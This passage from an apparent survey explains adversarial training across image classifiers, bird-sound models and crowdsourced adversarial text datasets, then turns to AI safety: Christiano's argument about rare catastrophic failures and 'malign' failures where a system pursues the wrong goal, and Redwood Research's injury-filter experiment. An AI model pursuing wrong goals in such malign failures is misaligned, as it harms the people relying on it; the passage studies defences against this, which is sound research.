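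Xie and colleagues' method, AdvProp, therefore keeps two sets of normalisation layers, a main set and an auxiliary set, while the two kinds of picture share all the other layers. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean photographs.
2. Attack the network, with its auxiliary layers switched in, to make an adversarial copy of each photograph.
3. Calculate the loss on the clean photographs using the main layers.
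4. Calculate the loss on the adversarial copies using the auxiliary layers.
5. Add the two losses and adjust the parameters to lower the total.

After training, the developers discard the auxiliary layers, so the finished network is no larger or slower than an ordinary one. The table gives accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs for networks whose training images included some with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel.

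| Network | Ordinary training | Mixed batches, shared statistics | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

Both ResNets gained accuracy with separate statistics and lost accuracy without them. Separate statistics made little difference for the largest EfficientNet on these photographs, since mixed batches alone had already raised its accuracy by 0.6 points.

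The gains were much larger on unusual pictures. EfficientNet-B7's error score on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other corruptions, fell from 59.4 to 52.9. Accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unmodified photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers. It rose from 21.8% to 26.6% on Stylized-ImageNet, which removes an object's texture but keeps its overall shape. Separate statistics did matter here, since mixed batches with shared statistics gave 56.0, 40.4% and 25.1% on the same three tests.

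Xie and colleagues measured how differently a network processes clean and adversarial images by running clean photographs through AdvProp networks with the auxiliary layers meant for adversarial images. With the rest of the network unchanged, accuracy fell by 3.4 points for EfficientNet-B0 and 1.9 points for EfficientNet-B7. A change that people can barely see therefore shifts a network's internal values enough that settings suited to one kind of image work noticeably worse for the other. The smaller drop for B7 suggests that large networks represent the two kinds more similarly, which would explain why B7 could learn from a mixture without special treatment.

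### Transformers and larger training sets

*Fast AdvProp* (2022), which seeks a version of the method that needs less computation, repeated the original on ResNet-50. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on ImageNet and by 4 to 6.5 points on corrupted, stylised and redrawn images. *RobustART* (2021) tested several designs trained on batches that were half clean and half adversarial. This training raised clean accuracy for transformers and for MLP-Mixers, another alternative to convolutional networks, but lowered it for convolutional networks. The result fits Xie and colleagues' explanation, because transformers have no batch normalisation, but the designs also differ in many other ways.

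Because transformers lack the layers that AdvProp splits, Herrmann and colleagues changed the attack instead. Their pyramid attack adds together changes at three scales: up to 6/255 for single pixels, 60/255 for blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, and 120/255 for blocks of 32 by 32. A change to a whole block resembles a change in lighting, so it can be large without hiding the object. They also used dropout, switching off the same parts of the network for each clean picture and its altered copy.

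Pyramid training raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet from 79.92% to 81.71%, while training against an attack on individual pixels raised it to 80.42%. Random changes with the same pyramid structure gave only 80.06%, so most of the gain depended on searching for changes that the network handled badly. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) reports similar gains from a variant that trains up to 70% faster.

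Wang, Li and colleagues scaled up training for robustness to a model with a billion parameters and more than a billion captioned images from the web. Robust accuracy on ImageNet, against changes of up to 4/255, reached 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous record. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025) reached 71.54% with the help of generated images. These results show that robustness improves with scale. Measuring how much this training lowers typical accuracy would also require training the same models on the same images without an attack.

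### Bird recordings from new places

If adversarial training makes up for gaps in the data, the benefit should be clearest on test data from a different source. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) tested this on sound in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*. People had made the training recordings of individual birds, usually with the song isolated and clear. The test recordings came from fixed microphones in the field, which also pick up wind, other noises and several birds singing at once. Each model trained only on the species in its test set, so an unfamiliar species could not explain a low score.

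Heinrich and colleagues tested two networks that share most of their design. Both receive a spectrogram, a picture of how the energy at each pitch changes over time, and the attack slightly altered this picture. They chose the size of the attack using one collection of recordings and tested the networks on seven others. The score is average precision, calculated for each species and then averaged so that rare birds count as much as common ones.

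| Test set | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | AudioProtoPNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PER | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| NES | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| UHH | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| HSN | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| NBP | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SSW | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| SNE | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

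The gains were large on PER, a set with heavy background noise and many overlapping songs, and close to zero on NBP, where ordinary training already did well. Heinrich and colleagues also estimated how far each test set differed from its training data. Gains tended to be larger on sets that differed more, but the rank correlation was 0.43, which could easily be chance with seven test sets. A second version of the training, in which the attack disrupts the network's internal representation instead of raising its loss, produced smaller gains but a stronger correlation of 0.75.

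The altered spectrograms may not account for all of the improvement. Heinrich and colleagues' training also perturbs the network's parameters, much as sharpness-aware minimisation does, and penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered inputs. The comparison with ordinary training changes all three at once, so it does not separate their effects.

The networks also gained accuracy on field recordings without becoming very robust. The attack used in training took a single step and could change each spectrogram value by up to 0.1. A ten-step attack limited to half that size still removed almost all of both networks' performance. Because the improvement on new recordings did not depend on withstanding the worst permitted change, regularisation is a more likely explanation than the filling of particular gaps, such as missing recordings of wind.

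### When robust networks rely on backgrounds

Adversarial training can also make a network do worse when the source changes. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied spurious features, which go along with the right answer in the training data but don't determine it. The background of a photograph is a common example. They derived the worst-case loss of a linear model with weights $w$ on inputs with a bell-shaped distribution:

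$$\sigma^2 + 2c\,\epsilon\,\|w\|\,\sigma + \epsilon^2\|w\|^2,\qquad c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the ordinary squared error, $\epsilon$ is the size of the attack, and $\|w\|$ is the most the output can change per unit of attack. The model can lower its worst-case loss by reducing $\|w\|$, and sometimes the easiest way to do this is to use a spurious feature.

Suppose that the right output equals an object feature with variance 1, and that a background feature always equals the object feature in the training data. Linear models with weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) on these features both fit the data perfectly. An attacker who can change the input by a vector of length at most $\epsilon$ can shift the first model's output by up to $\epsilon$, but the second's by only about $0.71\epsilon$, because the change must be split between two features. Adversarial training therefore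 favours the second model. In a new place, where the background varies independently of the object, the first model still makes no errors, while the second has an average squared error of 0.5.

A separate limit on each feature removes this advantage, because the attacker can then change both features up to their limits and shift either model's output by $\epsilon$. But if the background feature is three times as large as the object feature, a model with weights (0, 1/3) also fits the training data, and the attacker can shift its output by only $\epsilon/3$. Adversarial training then favours this model, which ignores the object, and its average squared error rises to 2 when the link with the background breaks.

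By the same reasoning, removing one unintended feature can lead a network to rely on another, because adversarial training favours features that are hard to alter, whether or not they belong to the object. If the dog company's pictures carried a large visible logo as well as the artefact, training against faint pixel changes would reduce the network's reliance on the artefact but not on the logo, which might be easier to learn than the varied appearance of dogs.

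To test the theory on photographs, Moayeri and colleagues examined 20 ResNets that had gone through adversarial training on ImageNet. Ten had trained against changes of limited overall length and ten against changes with a limit per pixel. In one test, they pasted objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same class or from random pictures. The difference in accuracy between the two measures how much a network relies on the background. Nine of the ten networks trained with the length limit had a larger difference than ordinary networks. In the most extreme case they report, random backgrounds reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary one. Five of the ten networks trained with the per-pixel limit had larger differences, so there was no clear effect in either direction for that group.

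Another test used pictures of water birds and land birds, with matching backgrounds in 95% of the training pictures. All ten networks with the length limit and six of the ten with the per-pixel limit lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than ordinary networks did. The theory predicts this difference, since a per-pixel limit favours the background only when background features are large enough.

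Moayeri and colleagues also created a spurious feature by tinting images from half of the CIFAR-10 classes slightly red and images from the other half slightly green. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the network did under attack on test images with the same tints. Such a feature can therefore make a network more robust to small changes but less reliable on data from other sources.

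### Reusing robust networks for new tasks

On ObjectNet, the collection of household objects in unusual poses and places, the 20 ResNets trained for robustness lost more accuracy than their lower ImageNet scores would predict. Herrmann and colleagues instead raised a transformer's ObjectNet accuracy from 29.3% to 32.9% with pyramid training, a larger rise than on ImageNet. They used mixed batches and a different kind of attack. Adversarial inputs can thus help or hurt accuracy on ObjectNet, depending on how developers use them.

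In transfer learning, developers train a network on a large collection such as ImageNet and then adapt it to a new task, often by replacing only its last layer. According to Moayeri and colleagues, Salman and others found in 2020 that robust ImageNet networks were more accurate than ordinary ones on new tasks, though less accurate on ImageNet. A network can therefore learn better features even if it becomes less accurate on its original task.

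The experiment with bird pictures also tested transfer, and it shows a limit to this benefit. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new last layer. Misleading backgrounds reduced accuracy more with robust features than with ordinary ones, so better average accuracy on new tasks doesn't guarantee that a network recognises the intended object.

### Recent attempts to keep both accuracies

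Many researchers accept robustness as the goal and try to reduce the loss of typical accuracy that comes with it. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train two copies of a network, one on clean pictures and one on adversarial pictures. A third network's parameters are a running average of theirs. Later in training, the method periodically replaces both copies' parameters with this average, which keeps them from drifting too far apart. Each copy can use the training settings that suit its own task.

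In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) found that an attack on a robust network changed its outputs less when it succeeded than when it failed, as measured on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the network has learned to ignore the attack's changes to these pictures, perhaps too well, and that the problem is a class boundary too close to the pictures. Their method encourages the outputs to change steadily along the path from the original picture to the altered one, as long as the final answer stays the same. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues combine a similar idea with weaker attacks on pictures close to the boundary.

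Both methods improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, compared with four standard forms of adversarial training and at least a dozen recent alternatives. Because these comparisons are with other robust networks, the gains mean that adversarial training now reduces accuracy on unaltered images by less than before, but they don't show that it beats ordinary training on those images.

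*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines which training pictures do harm. The baseline network got 87.19% of CIFAR-10 test pictures right without an attack and 51.80% with one. During training, its accuracy under attack on new pictures began to fall just as it started to fit the 10,000 hardest training pictures. Lee and colleagues found that an attack makes hard pictures much harder but easy ones only slightly harder, so the network can fit the hard ones only by memorising them. To remedy this, they train the network towards less certain labels for harder pictures.

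This finding suggests another reason why typical accuracy falls. Feldman argued that memorising unusual examples improves typical accuracy when rare cases make up much of the data. If robust training makes such examples harder to learn, or works better when the network partly ignores them, accuracy may fall mainly on rare cases. Lee and colleagues' experiments concern robustness and don't test this directly.

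### Perturbation size, amount of data and kind of test

The size of the permitted change explains some of the disagreement between studies. Xie and colleagues note that earlier experiments with mixed batches had allowed changes of up to 16/255 and always lost accuracy, while their own allowed at most 4/255 and used stronger networks. EfficientNet-B0 still did slightly worse at 4/255 than with ordinary training, but it did slightly better at 2/255 and best at 1/255, where it reached 77.6%. EfficientNet-B7 did best with AdvProp at 6/255. When Wang, Li and colleagues increased the number of attack steps in the last stage of training from one to three, clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.0% and robust accuracy rose from 50.6% to 52.5%. Other factors also matter, since the pyramid attack makes far larger changes to pixels and still raises accuracy.

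More training data doesn't necessarily remove the benefit. Tsipras and colleagues saw the gain on MNIST fade as the training set grew, but mixed training still helps on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. Herrmann and colleagues also trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many, and training with the single-pixel attack raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.42% to 84.82%. The benefit seems to depend on the amount of data relative to the size of the network. AdvProp raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points for EfficientNets smaller than B4 and by at least 0.6 points for those larger than B4, as expected if it works by preventing overfitting.

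Whether adversarial training looks helpful or harmful can depend on the test. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that further adversarial training of ResNet-50s helped them with structural variations in images but not with changes in colour. For the 20 networks that Moayeri and colleagues tested, accuracy on corrupted photographs stayed in proportion to ImageNet accuracy, because blur and noise damage the object and the background alike. The networks' greater reliance on backgrounds showed only when objects appeared in unfamiliar surroundings, so a developer who tested only for corruptions would have missed it.

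## Text examples written to fool a model, and what training on them does

Changing one word of a sentence can reverse its meaning, which a faint change to a photograph does not do. This makes it hard to check automatically whether altered text still has the same right answer, so researchers have often paid people to write adversarial text instead. Most of the controlled experiments date from 2017 to 2023. Current models are far stronger than those tested, so the differences between training methods are more informative than the scores.

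### Cues left by dataset writers

In natural language inference, a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). For two large collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, paid workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in the hypothesis, without the premise. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI's test examples and about 53% of MultiNLI's, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label. Poliak and others found the same weakness elsewhere. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), their hypothesis-only models did better than always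 giving the most common label on six of ten datasets.

The workers had habits that gave the label away. To contradict a premise, they often used words such as "nobody" or "never". To write a sentence that had to be true, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". SNLI's instructions may have encouraged this, because their example of an entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors." To write neutral sentences, the workers added a reason or a purpose, which also made the sentences longer.

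Each of these examples is correct by itself, but the collection has too few cases that break the habits, such as entailed sentences containing "nobody". Wording and logical relation are therefore partly confounded.

Full models, which saw both sentences, seemed to use the same cues. The best of three that Gururangan and colleagues tested correctly labeled 93.4% of the SNLI examples that the simple classifier had got right, but only 72.7% of the others. Some of the others may be harder for unrelated reasons. Deleting the easy examples can replace one cue with another. If developers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

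### Distractor sentences

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) looked for a similar weakness in question answering. They used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. They added one irrelevant sentence to the end of the paragraph. To write this sentence, a program altered the question, for example changing "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" to a question about NBC and foreign distribution. It then combined the altered question with a made-up answer to produce the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." People corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the real answer.

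Across 16 models, the attack lowered the average F1 score from 75.4% to 36.4%. F1 measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one. The attack tried up to five sentences on each model and kept the most damaging. One sentence picked at random still lowered the models' average to about 47%, while people's score fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%.

When four of the models went from a correct answer to a wrong one, they took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. Jia and Liang point out that this is the opposite of the usual error in image classifiers, which react to changes that shouldn't matter. These models missed a difference that changed the meaning. Looking for a phrase near words from the question had probably worked on most of SQuAD, so training on it did little to teach the models to check whether the sentence was about the right thing.

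Training on distractors did not fix this. Jia and Liang retrained one model on the original data plus a distractor for every example. Its score under the original attack rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, and its score on unaltered paragraphs barely changed, from 75.8% to 75.1%. But when they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different made-up answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2%, compared with 34.3% without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject particular names.

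### Writing, checking and retraining

People can vary their attacks more than a fixed program can. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had paid workers attack inference models over three rounds. Each round worked as follows:

1. A worker received a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a hypothesis to fit.
2. The worker saw the model's prediction. If it was right, the worker could try again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times later.
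3. Two other people checked each hypothesis that had fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements.
4. The researchers trained a new model on the old and new examples, and the next round began with new passages.

The training data also included the unsuccessful attempts, but the test sets contained only checked examples that had fooled the model. In the first round, 18.3% of attempts were confirmed to have fooled the model. The rate fell to 8.1% in the second round and was 8.6% in the third, which used more varied passages. The fall was due to a stronger model as well as new data, because the first round attacked BERT, a language model from 2018, and the later rounds attacked its stronger successor, RoBERTa.

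To measure the effect on typical performance, Nie and colleagues replaced about 163,000 of the 943,000 ordinary training examples with the same number of adversarial ones. RoBERTa's accuracy on adversarial examples from the first round rose from 48.0% to 73.3%. Its accuracy on ordinary examples barely changed, rising from 93.2% to 93.3% on SNLI and staying at 90.8% on the main part of MultiNLI. However, adding all three rounds of adversarial examples to BERT's ordinary training data lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI from 86.7% to 85.6%.

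Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned this procedure into a public website. It began with four tasks: inference, question answering, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. They argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for models in critical systems. They accept that adversarial writing can produce unnatural data. They cite work by Bartolo and others in which training only on adversarial questions hurt performance on ordinary ones, while training on both did not, and they recommend mixing the two.

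### A randomised trial

The comparison by Nie and colleagues did not show whether the gains came from trying to fool a model or from other differences, such as longer passages and different workers. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed these differences by randomly assigning workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, the second tried to fool another language model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without seeing any model.

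All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each taken from the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers received $0.75 per passage for writing five questions and marking the answers. Those in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. Each group produced about 50,000 questions. BERT and ELECTRA had both been trained on 23,100 existing questions about similar passages.

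Kaushik and colleagues then made three training sets for each attacked model. The first contained only questions that had fooled the model. The second contained questions chosen at random from the same group, whether or not they had fooled the model, and the third contained questions from the workers who saw no model. All three sets had the same number of questions for each passage, with about 11,300 questions in total per set for BERT and 14,600 for ELECTRA.

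They trained BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa on these sets, repeating each run ten times. They tested the trained models on three adversarial sets from earlier work and on 12 outside datasets, which included questions about news, biomedical texts, school textbooks and trivia. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on the BERT group's data. The last two columns are simple averages of the published scores.

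| Training questions | Held-out original questions | Three adversarial tests | Twelve outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.0% | 24.3% | 43.9% |
| Adversarial, chosen at random | 50.6% | 33.5% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 41.4% | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Original 23,100 | 73.5% | 26.7% | 46.6% |
| Original plus standard | 73.0% | 28.7% | 47.7% |
| Original plus random adversarial | 72.8% | 37.0% | 47.0% |
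| Original plus those that fooled BERT | 72.6% | 36.9% | 42.2% |

Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions but usually hurt their performance on other tests. On 11 of the 12 outside tests, RoBERTa did worse after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on standard ones. The exception was DROP, which requires reasoning about numbers and was also collected adversarially. Results for the other models were broadly similar, although ELECTRA's advantage on adversarial tests mostly disappeared when its training also included the original questions.

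Most of the harm came from keeping only the successful questions. Training on the random selection helped just as much on adversarial tests, and its average on the outside tests was only about one point below that of standard questions. Faulty questions may be part of the reason. If a worker marks the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly counts as fooled. If 5% of all questions have a wrong answer on record and 25% fool the model, the faulty ones could make up a fifth of the successful set. Kaushik and colleagues had other people check about 20% of the questions and discarded all the work of careless writers, but some errors probably remained.

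The bonus also changed what workers asked about. Of the 1,130 held-out questions in each set, 148 began with "when" in the standard set, 103 in the random adversarial set and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers had little reason to ask for them. An outside test with many questions about dates, people and places would then favour models trained on the standard set.

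When the training data included the original questions, accuracy on held-out original questions stayed within about one percentage point of its starting value. Training on the questions that had fooled BERT did not noticeably reduce that accuracy, but it lowered the average on outside test sets by more than four points.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

The trial had only one round of adversarial writing. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that adversarial data needs many rounds to be useful. They used natural language inference, with two labels instead of three, and limited the task to ten paragraphs from old books so that a model could improve quickly.

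They compared three ways of collecting hypotheses over 20 rounds. Some workers saw no model, others tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and the rest tried to fool a version that received further training after every round. Each method produced 11,000 hypotheses, of which about 7,000 passed a check by other workers. For the final test, researchers wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs without using a model, and 21 were too ambiguous to keep. The test was not adversarial, but the researchers aimed for difficult and varied examples, so it was not a sample of everyday sentences either.

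Ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, then stopped helping much. By round 20, the model trained on data from the updated-model group was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that model was right about 79% of the time. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still found them better value because a small number helped more than many ordinary ones.

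The improvement plausibly comes from updating the model. Suppose a model makes mistakes about numbers, negation and family relationships, and numbers are the easiest to exploit. In a single round, workers who want the bonus will write mostly about numbers. Training on their examples might fix that weakness and leave the other two, and it would reduce the share of ordinary sentences in the training data. Once tricks with numbers stop working on the updated model, the workers have to look for another weakness. After enough rounds, the examples could cover all three.

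The data fit this account. Workers fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate, but the updated model became harder to fool. The sentences they wrote against the updated model grew more complex from round to round and had the greatest variety of words and word pairs. Both adversarial sets contained fewer of the cues that Gururangan and colleagues had found than ordinary data did. A model given only the hypothesis was right 75.4% of the time on ordinary data and about 70% of the time on either adversarial set. Training on the data written against the fixed model also gave better results in the final test than training on ordinary data, so updating the model does not explain the whole gain.

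These results don't overturn the earlier trial, because Wallace and colleagues tested their models on paragraphs that had each supplied about 700 training examples, while Kaushik and colleagues tested on other datasets. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside datasets, training on any of the three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy as no extra training. Many rounds covered a narrow task better without measurably changing accuracy elsewhere.

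### Tests that penalise the attacked model

A test set made from one model's failures is biased against that model. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of inputs and their errors are independent. On a test made only of the first model's errors, the first model scores 0% and the second about 90%.

The same effect appears in Adversarial NLI. The RoBERTa models that workers tried to fool in the third round scored 20.4% on that round's test, while a BERT model also trained on the first two rounds scored 33.4%, about the same as guessing. On MultiNLI, RoBERTa scored 91.0% and BERT 86.3%. Training on all three rounds narrowed the difference, but RoBERTa still scored 44.4% on the third round, compared with 48.3% for XLNet, a language model of a different design that did slightly worse on MultiNLI.

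Phang, Chen and colleagues, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), also found signs that such tests lower the attacked model's scores the most. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the attacked model's results. Kiela and colleagues suggest having people attack several models of different designs at once.

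Examples written to fool a model depend less on that model when they are used as training data. Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, which no worker had attacked, on each of their three sets. It reached 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data from attacks on the fixed model and 85.8% with data from attacks on the updated one. The three sets ranked in the same order for RoBERTa, but ALBERT's advantage over ordinary data was about half as large.

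### Hard cases crowding out ordinary ones

Adversarial collection also changes the proportions of easy and hard examples. If $p(h)$ is the share of examples at difficulty $h$ and $a(h)$ is the model's accuracy on them, then overall accuracy is

$$\sum_h p(h)\,a(h).$$

Suppose 90% of typical inputs are easy and 10% are hard, and a model gets 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. Its accuracy on typical inputs is 89.5%. After training on many more hard examples, it might get 92% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. Its accuracy on a test that is half hard would rise from 67.5% to 76%, but its accuracy on typical inputs would fall to 88.8%.

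Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, measured this with images, whose difficulty they knew from the error rates of many earlier classifiers. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, half chosen at random and half from the hardest available. A simple network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 43.2% to 33.8%, and to 24.5% when they also removed many easy photographs. A convolutional network's accuracy fell only from 77.1% to 76.7%, and to 75.4% with the easy photographs removed. On handwritten digits, a convolutional network became slightly more accurate. Hard examples seem to interfere with learning easy ones mainly when a network has trouble learning both.

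The formula can also estimate typical accuracy from a test with too many hard examples, by weighting each difficulty level according to its usual frequency. For the convolutional network trained on the half-and-half mixture, this gave 76.4%, close to the measured 76.7%. The method works only if the hard examples are a fair sample of naturally occurring examples of the same difficulty. Sentences that people write to fool a model are not a fair sample, so the writers' choices still affect the estimate.

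Adversarial collection can also leave out ambiguous cases, because checkers discard examples that people disagree about. In *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, Li and Michael (2022) trained RoBERTa on ordinary inference data, on Adversarial NLI, or on both, then tested the models on about 3,100 ordinary examples, each labelled by 100 people. The models were similarly accurate, but the one trained only on adversarial data was much too confident, especially where people disagreed. Adding ordinary data fixed this. However, the ordinary set was almost six times as large and came from the same collections as the test examples, so the missing ambiguous cases may not fully explain the overconfidence.

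### Word swaps and imitations of human attacks

Human attacks are expensive, so developers would like programs to generate similar ones. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) compared ways of doing this in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*. They started with a BERT model trained on ordinary data and the first round of Adversarial NLI, then added synthetic examples based on that round. The later rounds served as human attacks the model had not seen.

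TextFooler and BERT-Attack are programs that replace important words with similar ones. The other two methods trained T5, a text-generating language model, on the first-round attacks. In direct imitation, T5 received a premise and a label and wrote a new hypothesis. In guided imitation, a small classifier also steered the choice of words towards the intended label. This method often recombined existing attacks. For example, it combined a sentence about the population of Nassau County with another about the Crystal Mountain Resort to produce a claim that Crystal Mountain's population had increased.

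| Added training data | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 2 | Accuracy, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Guided imitation | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Training on word swaps gave little or no protection against later human attacks and made the model much worse on the first round. Training on imitations improved accuracy on all three rounds, but even the best results on the later rounds were modest, since guessing would give about 33%. Sinha and colleagues did not ask people to attack the improved models, which might have had new weaknesses. On a second task, detecting hate speech, the gains on later rounds were about the size of the statistical error.

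Wrong labels do not fully explain why training on word swaps failed. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples from each of three methods and found correct labels on 51% of TextFooler's, 39% of those from direct imitation and 78% of those from guided imitation. Training on the direct imitations helped even though they had the most wrong labels. TextFooler was the strongest attack but not the most useful for training. Its correctly labelled examples fooled the original model 96% of the time, compared with 76% to 78% for the imitations, but its small edits probably have little in common with the ways people try to mislead a model.

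Sinha and colleagues also report that training on the imitations lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI and MultiNLI examples, which had not happened when Nie and colleagues mixed human-written examples into RoBERTa's training data.

### Problems that a program can check

As models improved, workers without special training found it harder to fool them, and Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to take over. By 2025 and 2026, automatic checking had become an important alternative for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models partly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can verify. Another model can write the problems, and the checking program replaces the people who used to confirm the labels.

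The most useful problems for this training are those the model solves some of the time. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that problem. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing. With eight attempts and a 1% chance of success on each, all eight fail about 92% of the time. With a 50% chance, the eight attempts include both successes and failures more than 99% of the time. Developers therefore have a reason to reward a problem-writing model for problems that the other model sometimes solves. If they rewarded it only for failures, it could succeed by writing impossible or faulty problems. Similarly, in the trial by Kaushik and colleagues, a worker could earn a bonus for a question whose recorded answer was wrong.

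Automatic checking removes some labelling errors, but the problems still depend on a particular model's weaknesses and cover only tasks that a program can verify. A model that improves on difficult mathematics may therefore not improve on ordinary requests. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on equal numbers of problems, one on problems chosen for difficulty and the other on problems chosen at random, and comparing them on ordinary requests from an independent source.

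## Adversarial training of language models for safety

A wrong answer in those experiments only lowered a model's accuracy. Researchers who study the risks of more powerful AI systems worry about failures that people could not undo. In 2018, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argued that good average performance is not enough for such systems, because a system that does well on nearly every input could still cause irreversible damage the one time it fails. The failure might come from an input unlike the training data, or it might be too rare to have appeared in tests.

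Christiano considered three remedies. One was adversarial training, in which an adversary looks for inputs that lead to a catastrophe. The others were verification, which means trying to prove that no input leads to bad behaviour, and transparency, which means examining a model's internal workings.

### What the search leaves behind

Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, summarises an ideal version of adversarial training that Christiano had described. Suppose a judge can look at any record of what a system observed and did, and decide whether it was catastrophic. With unlimited computing power, developers could try the system in every possible environment, train away each catastrophe the judge identified, and repeat until none remained. Shah points out that in some environments a disaster happens whatever the system does, so either developers must restrict the environments or the judge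 must assess the system's actions as well as the outcomes.

Christiano himself raised the main objection to relying on a real search, which has to stop at some point. He considers it inevitable that use in the world will reveal kinds of failure that developers can't find. Real failures don't follow a neat rule, but suppose it takes $2^N$ seconds to find the $N$-th one. A thousand machines searching for a month would have about 2.6 billion seconds in total, enough to find 31 failures. A million copies of the finished system running for a year would have about $3\times10^{13}$ seconds. If failures turned up at the same rate in use as in the search, 44 would appear, including 13 that nobody had trained against. A search 1,000 times as efficient would find only about 10 more.

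He hoped to make the problem easier by concentrating on malign failures, in which a system applies its abilities to the wrong goal. Merely strange behaviour in an unfamiliar situation is a benign failure. Malign failures require competence, and training develops competence only in parts of a model that do something on the training data. Researchers might therefore find the source of a malign failure by looking inside the model while it processes ordinary training examples. But if developers repeatedly train away the failures they can recognise this way, those that remain may be ones they can't understand.

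Shah thinks an adversary with enough information about the model might find every failure, but doubts that anyone could know it had found them all. Random tests could not confirm this, because they seldom hit very rare failures.

### A filter for injuries in stories

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training on a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a language model trained on fan fiction that read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. The system was supposed to avoid introducing any new physical injury to a character. A classifier scored each proposed sentence for the risk of injury, and the system kept drawing new sentences until one scored low enough. The researchers counted any injury the classifier let through as a catastrophic failure.

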